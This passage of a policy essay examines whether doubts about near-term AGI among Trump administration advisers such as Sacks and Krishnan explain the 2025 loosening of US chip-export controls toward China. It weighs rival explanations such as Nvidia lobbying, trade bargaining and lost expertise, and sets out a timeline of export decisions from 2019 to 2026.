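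How long he would remain right depends on how reliable agents become. If a job has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the whole job without a mistake about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), so a person has to watch it. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the job about 90 per cent of the time, and many employers would stop watching. Because a small improvement in each step can change so much about how people use agents, "people must still check" was a fair description of 2025 but a poor guide to later years.

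On jobs, Sacks repeated a saying that you won't lose your job to AI but to someone who uses AI better than you. Lichtenberg countered with a survey by the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, showing layoffs up 140 per cent in July 2025, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". One month of announcements is weak evidence, since firms like to blame technology for cuts they would have made anyway. Lichtenberg also cited Federal Reserve economists who thought a significant rise in productivity was the most likely outcome but warned that it could fade, as the gains from the light bulb did.

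Jason Calacanis, who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks, made a prediction that is hard to reconcile with Sacks's own. He said Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers with robots before 2030, then moved the date to 2035 when challenged. Zvi pointed out that full replacement on either schedule would require something like AGI, and wondered whether Sacks would call his co-host's forecast already false.

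### Krishnan and "imminent AGI"

Sriram Krishnan went further than Sacks, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong" in a post on X. He was the senior White House policy adviser for AI and a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Sacks had recruited him, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group.

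Zvi quoted Krishnan's post in full on 9 September 2025, along with replies to it about GPT-5, so Krishnan wrote it in the month or so after GPT-5's release, while he was in office and helping to carry out the policy. One later account places the remark in an interview he gave on leaving the White House in 2026, and he may well have repeated it then. But the 2025 post is better evidence of what he believed while in office, and it can't be hindsight about the events of 2026.

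Krishnan's sentence contains a claim about the world and a claim about the effects of talking about it. Zvi thought the first claim was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, because GPT-5 gave some indication of what OpenAI had ready. He thought Krishnan was plainly wrong if it meant within several years, which is the period that policy has to cover. Zvi also wrote that it now seemed to be an official White House position that AGI would not arrive any time soon. That overstated the evidence, which was posts by two advisers, in the same way as Klein's title about what the government knew.

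Krishnan could not prove his point with GPT-5 because, as Transformer explained, the model was a refinement, not significantly larger than its predecessors, so nobody should have expected a leap. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company was short of chips and had chosen to make a smart model that was cheap to run instead of another giant one. The step to GPT-5 also looked small because OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 since GPT-4, compared with only one intermediate model between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI also had an unreleased reasoning model that had won gold medals in the international olympiads for mathematics and informatics.

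Still, a disappointing launch is evidence of something, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Imagine an official who puts the chance of AGI by 2028 at 15 per cent. He thinks a launch as flat as GPT-5's had a 40 per cent chance of happening if AGI is that close, and a 70 per cent chance if it isn't. After the launch his estimate should be

(0.15 × 0.4) / (0.15 × 0.4 + 0.85 × 0.7) ≈ 0.09

The probability of early AGI therefore falls from 15 per cent to 9 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, he would have to believe that a disappointing launch was more than 17 times as likely in a world without early AGI as in a world with it. That is not credible, because the product's name was part of the problem.

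A fall from 15 to 9 per cent can still change a decision. If chip restrictions are worth having whenever the chance of fast progress exceeds 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, this official should now stop supporting them. An official who began at 40 per cent would fall only to about 28 and should still support them. Krishnan could have argued this way without claiming proof. He would have had to state his probabilities, and people could have disputed them.

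His claim that the idea was harmful doesn't depend on whether the idea was true, because even a true belief can distract officials from useful work. Krishnan thought the useful work was getting the world to use American AI. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reported that by September he was saying of the race that "the metric is market share". Zvi noticed that the administration had adopted this aim months before GPT-5 came out, so the model's weak reception can't have been the original reason for it.

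People in Washington were still receptive. Zvi quoted a policy specialist, Dave Kasten, who said that people who barely used AI had been asking him all week what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. The Financial Times reported that analysts thought AGI was "no longer considered a risk" in Washington. Many officials there seem to have revised their timelines because of GPT-5's reputation.

### Vance, Kratsios and the attack on the warnings

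Vice President JD Vance had set the tone at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, before Sacks or Krishnan said any of this. He told other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The American delegation included Krishnan but nobody from the AI Safety Institute. An essayist in the online magazine UnHerd noted that Vance promised in the speech to deregulate, to cripple America's adversaries and to put American workers at the centre, and that these promises are difficult to keep together.

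Vance also said in Paris that AI would never replace human beings. This was the closest anyone in the group came to giving a timeline, but he was talking about jobs. He explained his reasoning to Ross Douthat of the New York Times in May 2025. He said new technology usually makes workers more productive, and gave the example of bank tellers, whose work changed but did not disappear when cash machines arrived.

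Bank tellers kept their jobs because cash machines left them other tasks, such as selling loans, that people did better. AGI would also do the tasks that workers moved to. So the cash machine comparison is a good argument about AI that falls short of AGI, but any conclusion about AGI drawn from it assumes that AGI isn't coming.

In the same interview Vance said that he had read *AI 2027*, and he did not dismiss it. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he did not know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans might then find themselves at the mercy of Chinese AI. That worry would make little sense if he were certain that powerful AI could not be built. He sounded less sure of himself than he had in Paris, and his position was closer to Sullivan's.

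Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, mostly talked about AI's benefits. In April 2025 he told an audience of technologists that AI would be central to a new "Golden Age of America". That summer, the host of CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* introduced him as one of the key forces behind the plan. In September he told the United Nations Security Council that a fixation on "so-called existential risk" was a danger to progress. Neither speech depended on when AGI would arrive, so an official who expected it in three years and thought the engineers had it under control could have given both.

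Sacks used the phrase "doomer industrial complex" for the donors, think tanks and advocacy groups that warn about AI, implying that their warnings are the product of a lobby. Some of the groups do share a few wealthy funders, and it is fair to ask what difference that makes. But the phrase is about motives, and a forecast from a funded group can still be right, just as Sacks could be right about the market even though he had made his career investing in it.

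None of the four men gave a date for AGI. Krishnan denied that it was near, Sacks called it overhyped, Vance denied one of its consequences, and Kratsios attacked people who worried about its dangers.

### Dissent inside the administration

Dean Ball, who drafted most of the Action Plan, disagreed that progress had slowed. In August 2025, the month he left the White House, he wrote that frontier models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that people who saw a slowdown in GPT-5 were "fooling themselves". He was responding to a general mood and did not name Krishnan or Sacks, but his criticism applies to anyone who treated GPT-5 as proof of a slowdown.

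Ball's longer-term expectations were also far from theirs. Robert Wiblin, a podcaster who interviewed Ball after he left office, reported that Ball thought some form of superintelligence very likely within 20 years. Ball also called AI-assisted research on biological weapons "a real threat model, obviously", and he worried about the power of AI companies that might one day be worth $50 trillion. By Wiblin's account, he still defended a government that reacts to events over one that tries to get ahead of them.

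Ball wrote much of a strategy built around adoption, exports and light regulation, but he held beliefs about AI's future that Sullivan might have recognised. His complaint about the Biden years also differed from Sacks's. In an interview when he left, he said that Biden's administration had often seemed to use people worried about catastrophic risk as "useful idiots" for those who wanted to insert a political agenda into AI systems. He did not oppose rules in principle, and in the same interview he called it "insane" that companies might escape state regulation and legal liability merely by publishing some documents about their models.

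The China hawks on Mike Waltz's national security staff were the other group with a different outlook. The UnHerd essay, published in April 2025 when Waltz was still national security adviser, described them as heirs to Sullivan and Buchanan. In its account, they saw AI as the defining front in a new cold war and thought China must not reach superintelligence first. It divided them into those who wanted to speed America up and those who wanted to hold China back. The second camp favoured security tests of AI systems, secrecy about model designs, and export restrictions on knowledge as well as chips.

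This is one essayist's account of the factions, and it includes no statement by Waltz or his staff about when they expected AGI. Like Dunn in the invented meeting, who expected to retire before AGI arrived, a hawk can want chip restrictions for reasons that don't depend on AGI coming soon. The evidence that the hawks disagreed with Sacks is stronger on China than on timelines. Waltz had gone by May, and the staff reorganisation that followed moved most of the NSC's AI work to OSTP.

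Elon Musk was more alarmed than any of them. He had said on a podcast that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and the essayist thought Musk might have been one of the more moderating influences on Trump on this subject. But he was already leaving government. Outside it, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was predicting superintelligence, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked why nobody blew up the data centres. A voter who took their views as representative of Trump's movement would have concluded that it expected AGI and opposed it.

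### The forecasts and the evidence by late 2026

Expert forecasts in the autumn of 2025 varied widely, but few supported confidence that AGI was decades off. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 31 August that companies were "pretty well on track" to be able to build what his firm calls powerful AI by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027. Zvi thought that too fast but could not rule it out. Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry whose comments on GPT-5 the sceptics liked to quote, put AGI roughly 8 to 15 years away, between 2033 and 2040, which is within the working life of a chip factory planned in 2025.

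Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that some of these disagreements matter more than others for what people do now. Whether the most likely date is six or fifteen years away should make little difference, he said, but a rise from 20 to 50 per cent in the chance that AI fully automates AI research within three years should matter substantially. Sacks and Krishnan gave no figure for that chance.

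The AI labs' record of predicting their own progress gave the sceptics some support. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. By September, on Zvi's estimate, AI was generating about 40 per cent of all code and 20 to 25 per cent of the code that went into use. Amodei may have been thinking of Anthropic, where the share was probably higher, but he never made this clear. If he meant the whole economy, he badly overestimated how quickly other firms would change their habits.

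Shares like these say less about self-improvement than they seem to. If AI does a fraction s of the work of research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

When s, the automated share of the work, is 25 per cent, the work goes a third faster, which an outsider would hardly notice amid normal variation. At 90 per cent it goes ten times faster, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Nearly all of the acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few tasks that people still do. Those tasks may be the hardest to automate, and they include experiments that take time to run. A laboratory could automate most of its work without a take-off, or be close to one without any visible sign. This is another reason why the calm of August 2025 was weak evidence about whether a take-off was near.

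By September 2026 the warnings from inside the companies had become far more urgent. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (2026) described several from a single fortnight. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from Anthropic because he believed the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at around 10 per cent. Amodei then called for independent evaluators inside the companies and slower development in the United States and China, and Altman and Musk quickly supported him.

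Three competing chief executives had now asked for restraint at once, which fits poorly with Sacks's view that vigorous competition was healthy. But it is consistent with his observation that no single company was far ahead, since a clear leader's rivals would have had less to slow down. Companies at similar levels could still be alarmed, because several can approach something dangerous together.

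GZERO Media's columnist thought the warnings were vague about how AI would lead to extinction, and that the companies had good commercial reasons to describe their products as all-powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slower pace might suit them because both were struggling to finance and build data centres. This is a plausible explanation for the chief executives' warnings, but less so for those of an engineer who resigned.

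The columnist also rejected OpenAI's claim to have reached AGI, arguing that no AI system was yet better than most people at most tasks. By that definition, Krishnan's narrow claim that AGI would not arrive within a year had proved correct. But a year after he called the idea of imminent AGI effectively disproven, OpenAI was claiming to have reached it, and its critics were arguing about the definition. Altman himself dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

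The hardest part of Sacks's argument to judge is still self-improvement. In the autumn of 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. Neither he nor Coxon claimed that any system had already left its rivals behind, so their statements are consistent with what Sacks observed but contradict what he concluded from it. Both of them build these systems, and a better test than their statements would be whether the time between generations is shrinking for reasons other than larger budgets.

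Wang was reacting to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had announced that he believed he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. In Sacks's terms, a person had still chosen the problem, and other people still had to verify the proof, which nobody had yet done. But in August 2025 Sacks had been writing about models that needed heavy prompting to produce something of business value.

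## Rival explanations of the 2025 policy change

In 2025, the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule and let Nvidia sell more chips to China. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan called AGI overhyped that same year. Their doubts could explain the change, but there are at least five other explanations, and most of them would still work if every White House adviser had expected AGI by 2027.

### Belief about AGI

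Restricting chip sales costs money now in return for an advantage later, so its value depends on how much AI will matter by then. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) applies this reasoning to both administrations. If superintelligence was only a few years away and needed chips that only the United States had, delaying China briefly could give American firms a permanent advantage. The commentary attributes the tighter 2023 rules and the diffusion rule to this thinking.

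By February 2026 its author thought that gains from scaling had stalled. The leading models had become hard to tell apart, and the Chinese company Zhipu had built a model with similar coding abilities using only Chinese chips. If so, export restrictions mostly shut American suppliers out of the high end of the world's biggest chip market and leave it to Chinese suppliers.

Sehgal and Harrison (2025), in *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI*, a report for the investment firm Contrary, go further and say that such reasoning influenced the administration's decision to drop the diffusion rule in May 2025. They date the fading of excitement about AGI to mid-2025, a little late to explain a decision in May, but many researchers had doubts earlier. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites a March 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of nearly five hundred AI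 researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Many experts would therefore have agreed with an adviser who distrusted the companies' forecasts that spring.

The Brookings commentary is weaker evidence about motives because it argues that the administration may have been right, not why it acted, and it quotes no Trump official on superintelligence. Its claim of a plateau also soon looked outdated, since OpenAI was claiming to have reached AGI by that autumn. That doesn't weaken the belief explanation, because officials act on what they think at the time.

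### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Brookings took the idea that chip policy depends on superintelligence from Jake Sullivan. He and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, set it out in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, and Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints their article. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier or waiting to imitate. Two answers to each of three questions make eight possible worlds. In the four where China is racing, their advice on export controls is roughly this:

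| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches superintelligence | Tighten controls as far as anyone can enforce them | Useless if China has its own chips; helpful for buying time if it copies or steals models |
| AI levels off | Still valuable for slowing China | Less benefit, and in extreme cases harmful |

So a plateau alone doesn't justify selling chips. To justify selling them, someone who doubts that AGI is near must also believe that China can catch up easily. The Brookings author believes both, and Sacks probably did too, since his August 2025 remarks about companies overtaking one another and cheap open models were largely about how quickly others can copy a leader. The evidence on copying is mixed. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, claimed in December 2026 that the American lead over China was widening.

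Sullivan and Feldman tell officials to pick the world they think most likely, hedge against the dangerous ones, and pay attention to which policies they could reverse. This favours caution about chips, because a government that refuses a sale today can approve it next year, but it can't call back chips that have left the country. Refusing isn't perfectly reversible either, since it gives Chinese chipmakers customers whom Nvidia may never win back. Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* argues that the economic case for controls is weak if the sceptics are right, but that dropping them could be catastrophic if the sceptics are wrong.

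### Nvidia's access to the president

The Wire China reported in September 2025 that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had found a way to bypass the bureaucracy and make deals directly with Trump. When a reporter asked Trump that August about selling China a weaker version of Nvidia's next-generation chip, he said Huang was "coming to see me again about that".

Some of the timing fits the lobbying explanation. In April 2025, NPR reported that the White House had put planned curbs on the H20 on hold after Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club (Feng and Allyn 2025). According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Huang and other technology allies of the president also reportedly pressed the White House before it agreed to H200 sales that December.

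A year later Huang told two House committees that the White House had asked Nvidia for $25 million toward Trump's planned ballroom. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Says White House Asked for $25M Ballroom Gift* (2026) dates the pledge to October 2025, after the H20 licences and before the H200 announcement, and says that lawmakers have not established that it influenced policy. The timing is weak evidence of influence, because the two decisions were about four months apart. The fact that the White House asked for the money matters more. Nvidia and its competitor AMD had also agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from some chip sales to China. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) says national security and legal experts greeted that deal with disbelief. Trump may have allowed the sales as much in return for money as because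 Huang lobbied for them.

Access did not always work, since the administration restricted the H20 later that April despite the dinner. Companies also lobbied on both sides. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to the controls, notes that Anthropic told OSTP in March 2025 that it was important to keep strict limits on chips for China. If lobbying explains the policy, there must be a reason Nvidia's counted for more. One plausible reason is that Huang talked to the president, while Anthropic sent a document to a small office with little formal power.

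### Bargaining with Beijing

By May 2025 China had answered American controls with bans on critical minerals and rare earths, which the United States badly needed. Manufacturers use them in products such as electric cars, and Axios wrote in early June that Beijing held "all the leverage" on them. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post in the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes Washington easing its own threats so that adversaries won't cripple vital parts of the American economy.

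Officials could change the policy without changing their minds about AGI. In the earlier example, the gain from the restrictions if progress was fast was nine times the loss if it wasn't, so they were worth having if the chance of fast progress was above 10 per cent. Suppose China then threatens American factories, which raises the loss from 1 to 6 while the gain stays at 9. The threshold rises to 6/(9 + 6), or 40 per cent. An official who put the chance of fast progress at 25 per cent throughout should then switch from supporting the restrictions to opposing them.

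ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) says the H200 decision followed Trump's October 2025 summit with President Xi Jinping, where Trump said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips. The evidence linking the H20 decision to minerals is weaker. techovedas' *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Resume AI Chip Sales*, a second-hand account on a chip-industry site, says aides had noted Beijing's recent agreement to supply more rare earth magnets.

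The idea that the chips were part of a trade bargain has two difficulties. Sehgal and Harrison point out that the October truce left the chip controls untouched, so if chips were part of the bargain, neither side said so. Beijing also does not seem to have wanted these chips very much. Its own restrictions stopped Nvidia from selling all the H200s it had licences for, and according to Transformer it was reportedly asking instead for the advanced memory chips that go into AI processors. When Trump added Huang to his trip to Beijing in May 2026, a former Taiwanese legislator told Semafor that Trump wanted Huang there as a "bargaining chip". No H200 had yet been sold, so Trump may by then have been asking China to buy them.

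### What Republicans had already promised

Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's AI order, about five months before Trump named Sacks AI czar, and Trump repealed it within days of taking office. They could want this without holding any view about AGI. Republicans disliked the order because it was Biden's, and because they thought it slowed companies down and forced left-wing ideas into AI systems. The administration gives much the same explanation. Trump's January 2025 order on AI called for systems free of ideological bias, and the dystopia Sacks warned about most was one of censorship.

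The platform's date rules out only the influence of people Trump later appointed. Donors or lobbyists who doubted that AGI was near could still have influenced the drafting, though there is no need to assume they did.

Party loyalty is a poor explanation of the chip sales. Trump and those around him have long been China hawks, as Transformer notes, and the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, quotes Krishnan himself speaking of an "existential race with China". Members of Congress from both parties tried to block or limit the sales. A president following his party's line would have scrapped the AI order but blocked the chip sales.

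### The specialists who left

To block the Commerce Department's 2023 proposal on Nvidia's sales to China, the White House needed people who understood what the chip could do and someone to bring the agencies together. Biden's specialists left with him. Most of the NSC's AI work moved to OSTP after the May 2025 reorganisation, and experienced people also left Commerce.

The loss of expertise could explain why Huang's access to Trump was so effective in 2025, because if nobody prepares the objections, the president hears mainly from the people who meet him. It doesn't explain what Trump wanted, and few people offer it as a complete explanation.

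Policy made without specialists should also be erratic, and for a while US policy was. Sehgal and Harrison describe a week in November 2025 in which Trump said that China could buy older Nvidia chips and then, four days later, was reportedly about to ban even the scaled-down ones. Beliefs about AGI are unlikely to have changed that quickly. But the Hindustan Times column, which calls Trump's handling of China a "nonprocess", blames the president's own habits, and a president who makes up policy from day to day might also have ignored a full staff of specialists.

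### The case that little changed

The AI Now Institute doubts that there was a major change to explain. It argues that under both presidents the US government acted as the "chief enabler" of American AI companies, through investment, executive power and a reluctance to regulate. Sullivan gives this view some support. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he credits Trump's first administration with blocking China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, and says Biden's chip controls took that approach further.

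The idea of an AI race predates both Biden's presidency and Trump's second term. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and says American technology companies soon used it to fend off regulation. Phenomenal World (2025) notes that the cover of Trump's AI Action Plan carried the motto "Winning the Race". The Hindustan Times column argues that the US government has been fairly successful at keeping the most advanced chips from China under both presidents.

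AI Now also thinks that companies talk about AGI because it attracts investment, and mentions that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profit. If Biden's staff took their expectations from the companies, their belief in AGI came partly from the companies' business interests. This explanation probably underrates the staff, since Buchanan's essay on computing power came out in 2020, well before the commercial boom.

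The continuity argument is most useful for showing who benefits. Sullivan and Feldman call the controls part of an "implicit subsidy" for American AI firms, because the controls hold back Chinese competitors. Selling chips to China helps Nvidia instead. Both policies back American companies against China, but different companies benefit more. The argument's weakness is that it fits both refusing a sale and allowing it, so it can fit nearly anything. Testing it requires a specific prediction, such as that the limits on the best chips would survive.

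### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When decisions should come | What should stay put | If beliefs change but the president doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about AGI | After news about AI progress, or when people with other forecasts take charge | Policies that make sense at any speed of progress, such as using AI in government | Tighter chip limits and more testing |
| Nvidia's access | After Huang meets the president | Rules that don't affect Nvidia's sales, such as safety tests | No change while Huang keeps his access |
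| Trade with China | Around summits, truces and Chinese threats | Domestic policy | No change unless the talks change |
| Party and ideology | In the first weeks, whatever the news | Toughness toward China | No change until the party's views shift |
| Lost expertise | After staff leave, with sudden reversals | Older rules that need no new decisions | Little change until offices rehire specialists |
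| Continuity | No sharp break in January 2025 | Limits on the best chips, and support for American firms | Little change |

The departures of Sacks and Krishnan in 2026 are therefore a good test of belief against the other five explanations, but they don't help much in choosing among those five. Safety testing is more useful for that. Neither Nvidia nor Beijing had much reason to care whether the Commerce Department tested American models, so a change in testing policy points to belief or party. Chip sales to China point to belief, access or trade. Belief is the only explanation that easily covers both policies, but a party promise and a persuasive chief executive could have produced them separately.

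The test of 2026 also requires identifying which belief changed. An official who becomes frightened of what existing models can do to computer networks may want more model testing while still expecting AGI in 2045.

### Advisers chosen for their views

These causes could easily have worked together on a single decision. Trump likes deals, Huang offered him one, nobody on the NSC staff was there to object, the trade talks provided an occasion, and Sacks gave a reason that sounded like national strategy. If any two of these would have been enough, removing a third would not have changed the decision, even though it contributed. So if a decision stands after an adviser leaves, that is weaker evidence against his influence than it looks.

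The advisers' beliefs may have followed from the policy rather than causing it. Sullivan says he expected unpredictability when he left office because Trump has always had an instinct to get along with strong leaders and "do deals with them". Sullivan is a critic and was speaking a year later, but if he is right, Trump's preference for deals came before the advisers.

A president who wants to sell more chips could end up with a sceptical adviser without ever asking anybody about AGI. In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidates for the job, 40 expect AGI soon and 60 don't. People who expect AGI soon are warier of selling chips, so only 10 of the 40 support his policy, compared with 50 of the 60. If he picks at random from his supporters, he will pick a sceptic five times out of six. A historian might well conclude, wrongly, that the adviser's scepticism caused the looser policy.

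Krishnan could have sincerely believed everything he said about AGI and still have been chosen in this way. An adviser chosen this way may still be important. According to techovedas, Huang and Sacks both argued that America had to export its technology to win the AI race, and a president with only a mild preference for selling might have needed such an argument before he acted. Trump also appointed people who disagreed with Sacks, including Mike Waltz and Dean Ball, so he probably wasn't screening anyone for their AGI timeline, although the invented example assumes he was.

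The same problem affects the evidence from 2026, because Trump chose the successors too. If policy tightened after the sceptics left, he may have changed his own mind first and then picked people who agreed with him. If it stayed loose, Nvidia's access may have been enough to sustain a policy that it could not have started alone. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Tells House Panel* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive that November, after a scandal, when Trump intervened. Within days, Trump suggested that he might not mind selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips once newer ones had made them "somewhat obsolete", according to *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026). A president could give that reason whatever he believed about AGI timelines.

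## Chip exports before and after the change of administration

Beliefs about AGI should matter more for chip exports than for almost any other policy, because the value of a chip restriction depends on how powerful AI becomes. From 2019 to 2026, officials under Trump, Biden and then Trump again made about a dozen major decisions on chips, but never publicly said that the reason for any of them was that AGI was approaching.

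| Date | Decision | Who decided | Reason given in public | Reason others reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Cut Huawei off from American technology | Trump's Commerce Department | National security, sanctions on Iran | Alarm at China's chip industry |
| October 2022 | Restrict AI chips and chipmaking machines for China | Biden, on a plan by NSC staff | Weapons work and code-breaking | Expected progress in AI |
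| October 2023 | Lower the limits | White House and three agencies, over Commerce's objections | Closing gaps | Nvidia's redesigned chips |
| December 2024 | Restrict advanced memory | Biden's Commerce Department | China's military use of AI | TSMC chips possibly made for Huawei |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule | Biden's White House and Commerce | Misuse and diversion of chips | Purchases through third countries; for some officials, a race to AGI |
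| April 2025 | Require licences for the H20 | Trump administration | Risk of use in Chinese supercomputers | Unclear |
| May 2025 | Drop the diffusion rule | Commerce, after a campaign by Sacks | Burden on companies, offence to partners | Nvidia's lobbying, fading belief in AGI |
| May 2025 | Agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Trump | Spreading American technology | Gulf investment |
| July 2025 | Programme to export American AI | Trump | Less reliance on rivals' AI | Market share |
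| July–August 2025 | Let H20 sales resume for a 15 per cent share | Trump | The chip is obsolete | Huang's lobbying, rare earths |
| December 2025 | Allow H200 sales with a 25 per cent charge | Trump | Jobs and American technology leadership | Huang's lobbying |
| November 2026 | Restrict remote access to chips | Treasury and NSC staff, through Commerce | Closing a way round the controls | The scandal over Nvidia's customer Megaspeed |

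### From Huawei to the diffusion rule

In May 2019 Trump's Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, which meant companies needed a licence to supply it with American technology. The listing did much less damage than officials had promised. Suppliers argued that goods not shipped from the United States weren't American exports, and Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that the episode was "a humbling experience" for the administration. In 2020 the department closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for a chip made in Taiwan if the factory used American machines or software to make it. Washington could now stop TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from supplying Huawei.

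Trump was willing to bargain over the Huawei restriction as early as June 2019, when he said after meeting Xi Jinping in Osaka that American companies could go on selling to the firm. That was almost six years before Sacks and Krishnan joined the White House, so his habit of treating security restrictions as negotiable did not come from them.

Biden's staff applied the foreign direct product rule to a whole country, China. In August 2022 Commerce told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. China was then holding military exercises around Taiwan in response to a visit by House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. A former official said the exercises created an "enabling environment" for a decision that was already well advanced. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, which Nvidia was about to produce in quantity. Under the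 full rules of 7 October, licensing officers would refuse applications for China by default. Officials justified the rules by citing China's weapons work, but Chhabra later said the main motive was where AI was heading.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which fell within the limits because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 Biden's officials banned those as well. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was weak enough to sell in China under the new limits and was still legal when Biden left office. His former officials maintain that they would eventually have banned it.

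Despite these rules, Nvidia's revenue in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent. Together these figures imply that total revenue grew nearly fivefold (3 × 21/13 ≈ 4.8). The controls therefore cost Nvidia the extra sales it might have made in a booming market. Nobody can measure those sales directly, so Nvidia and its critics can easily disagree about how much harm the controls did.

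In December 2024, after news that TSMC might have unwittingly made chips for Huawei, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI processors. It also extended US export controls to more foreign-made chipmaking machines, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands.

The diffusion rule followed in January 2025. It let the United States and 18 close allies buy AI chips more or less freely and kept the chips from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It capped every other country at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, though data centre operators that passed security checks could exceed the cap. The rule also covered the weights of the most capable closed models, which are the numbers set during training and needed to run a model.

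Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass". Michael Horowitz, who worked on it at Biden's Defense Department, said that the more American chips there are abroad, the more likely some are to reach China, but that tight limits create gaps in the market that Chinese companies could fill. This dilemma would exist even if AGI were fifty years away, though chips leaking to China would then do less harm.

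### Tighter toward China, looser elsewhere

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which the Biden administration had allowed. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited a risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios were all in the White House at the time, but no public account explains what they advised.

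On 13 May Commerce announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It objected that the rule burdened American firms and offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Five days earlier, Sacks had written in capitals on X that the rule "must go" if America was to win the AI race. His post did not mention AGI. He wanted "aggressive steps" against the diversion of chips to China, but he also wanted to allow legitimate sales to any partner that met "reasonable security conditions".

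Sullivan also wanted American chips sold abroad under security conditions, and the diffusion rule's exceptions for approved data centres were one way to do this. He and Sacks disagreed about how many conditions to set and whether to cap the total sold to a country. They could have disagreed about this even if they had expected AGI at the same time.

Trump landed in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement. During that week's tour he announced agreements to supply AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which Biden's officials had suspected of being routes for chips to China. The agreement with the UAE would reportedly have let it import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, far above the ceiling in the diffusion rule. But by late July the plan had stalled because officials feared that China might get access to the chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report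 summarised in Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). In November 2025 Commerce approved exports to one Saudi and one Emirati company, each of which could receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

The administration had promised to replace the diffusion rule, but by July it was debating whether to do so. Semafor noted that the lack of a new rule would give Trump more room in trade talks with China, a top priority for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Geoffrey Gertz, a policy analyst it interviewed, thought that "the tech side" had the upper hand over the administration's China hawks.

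### The H20 returns

The clearest case of the US bargaining with export controls in 2025 involved chip-design software. In May, the Trump administration restricted sales of the software to China in retaliation for Chinese limits on sales of rare earths and magnets. It lifted the restriction in July, after China agreed to resume some of those sales. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement under Biden, told The Wire China that American officials had always rejected China's charge that they used export controls for economic leverage, a denial that was no longer credible after the software episode.

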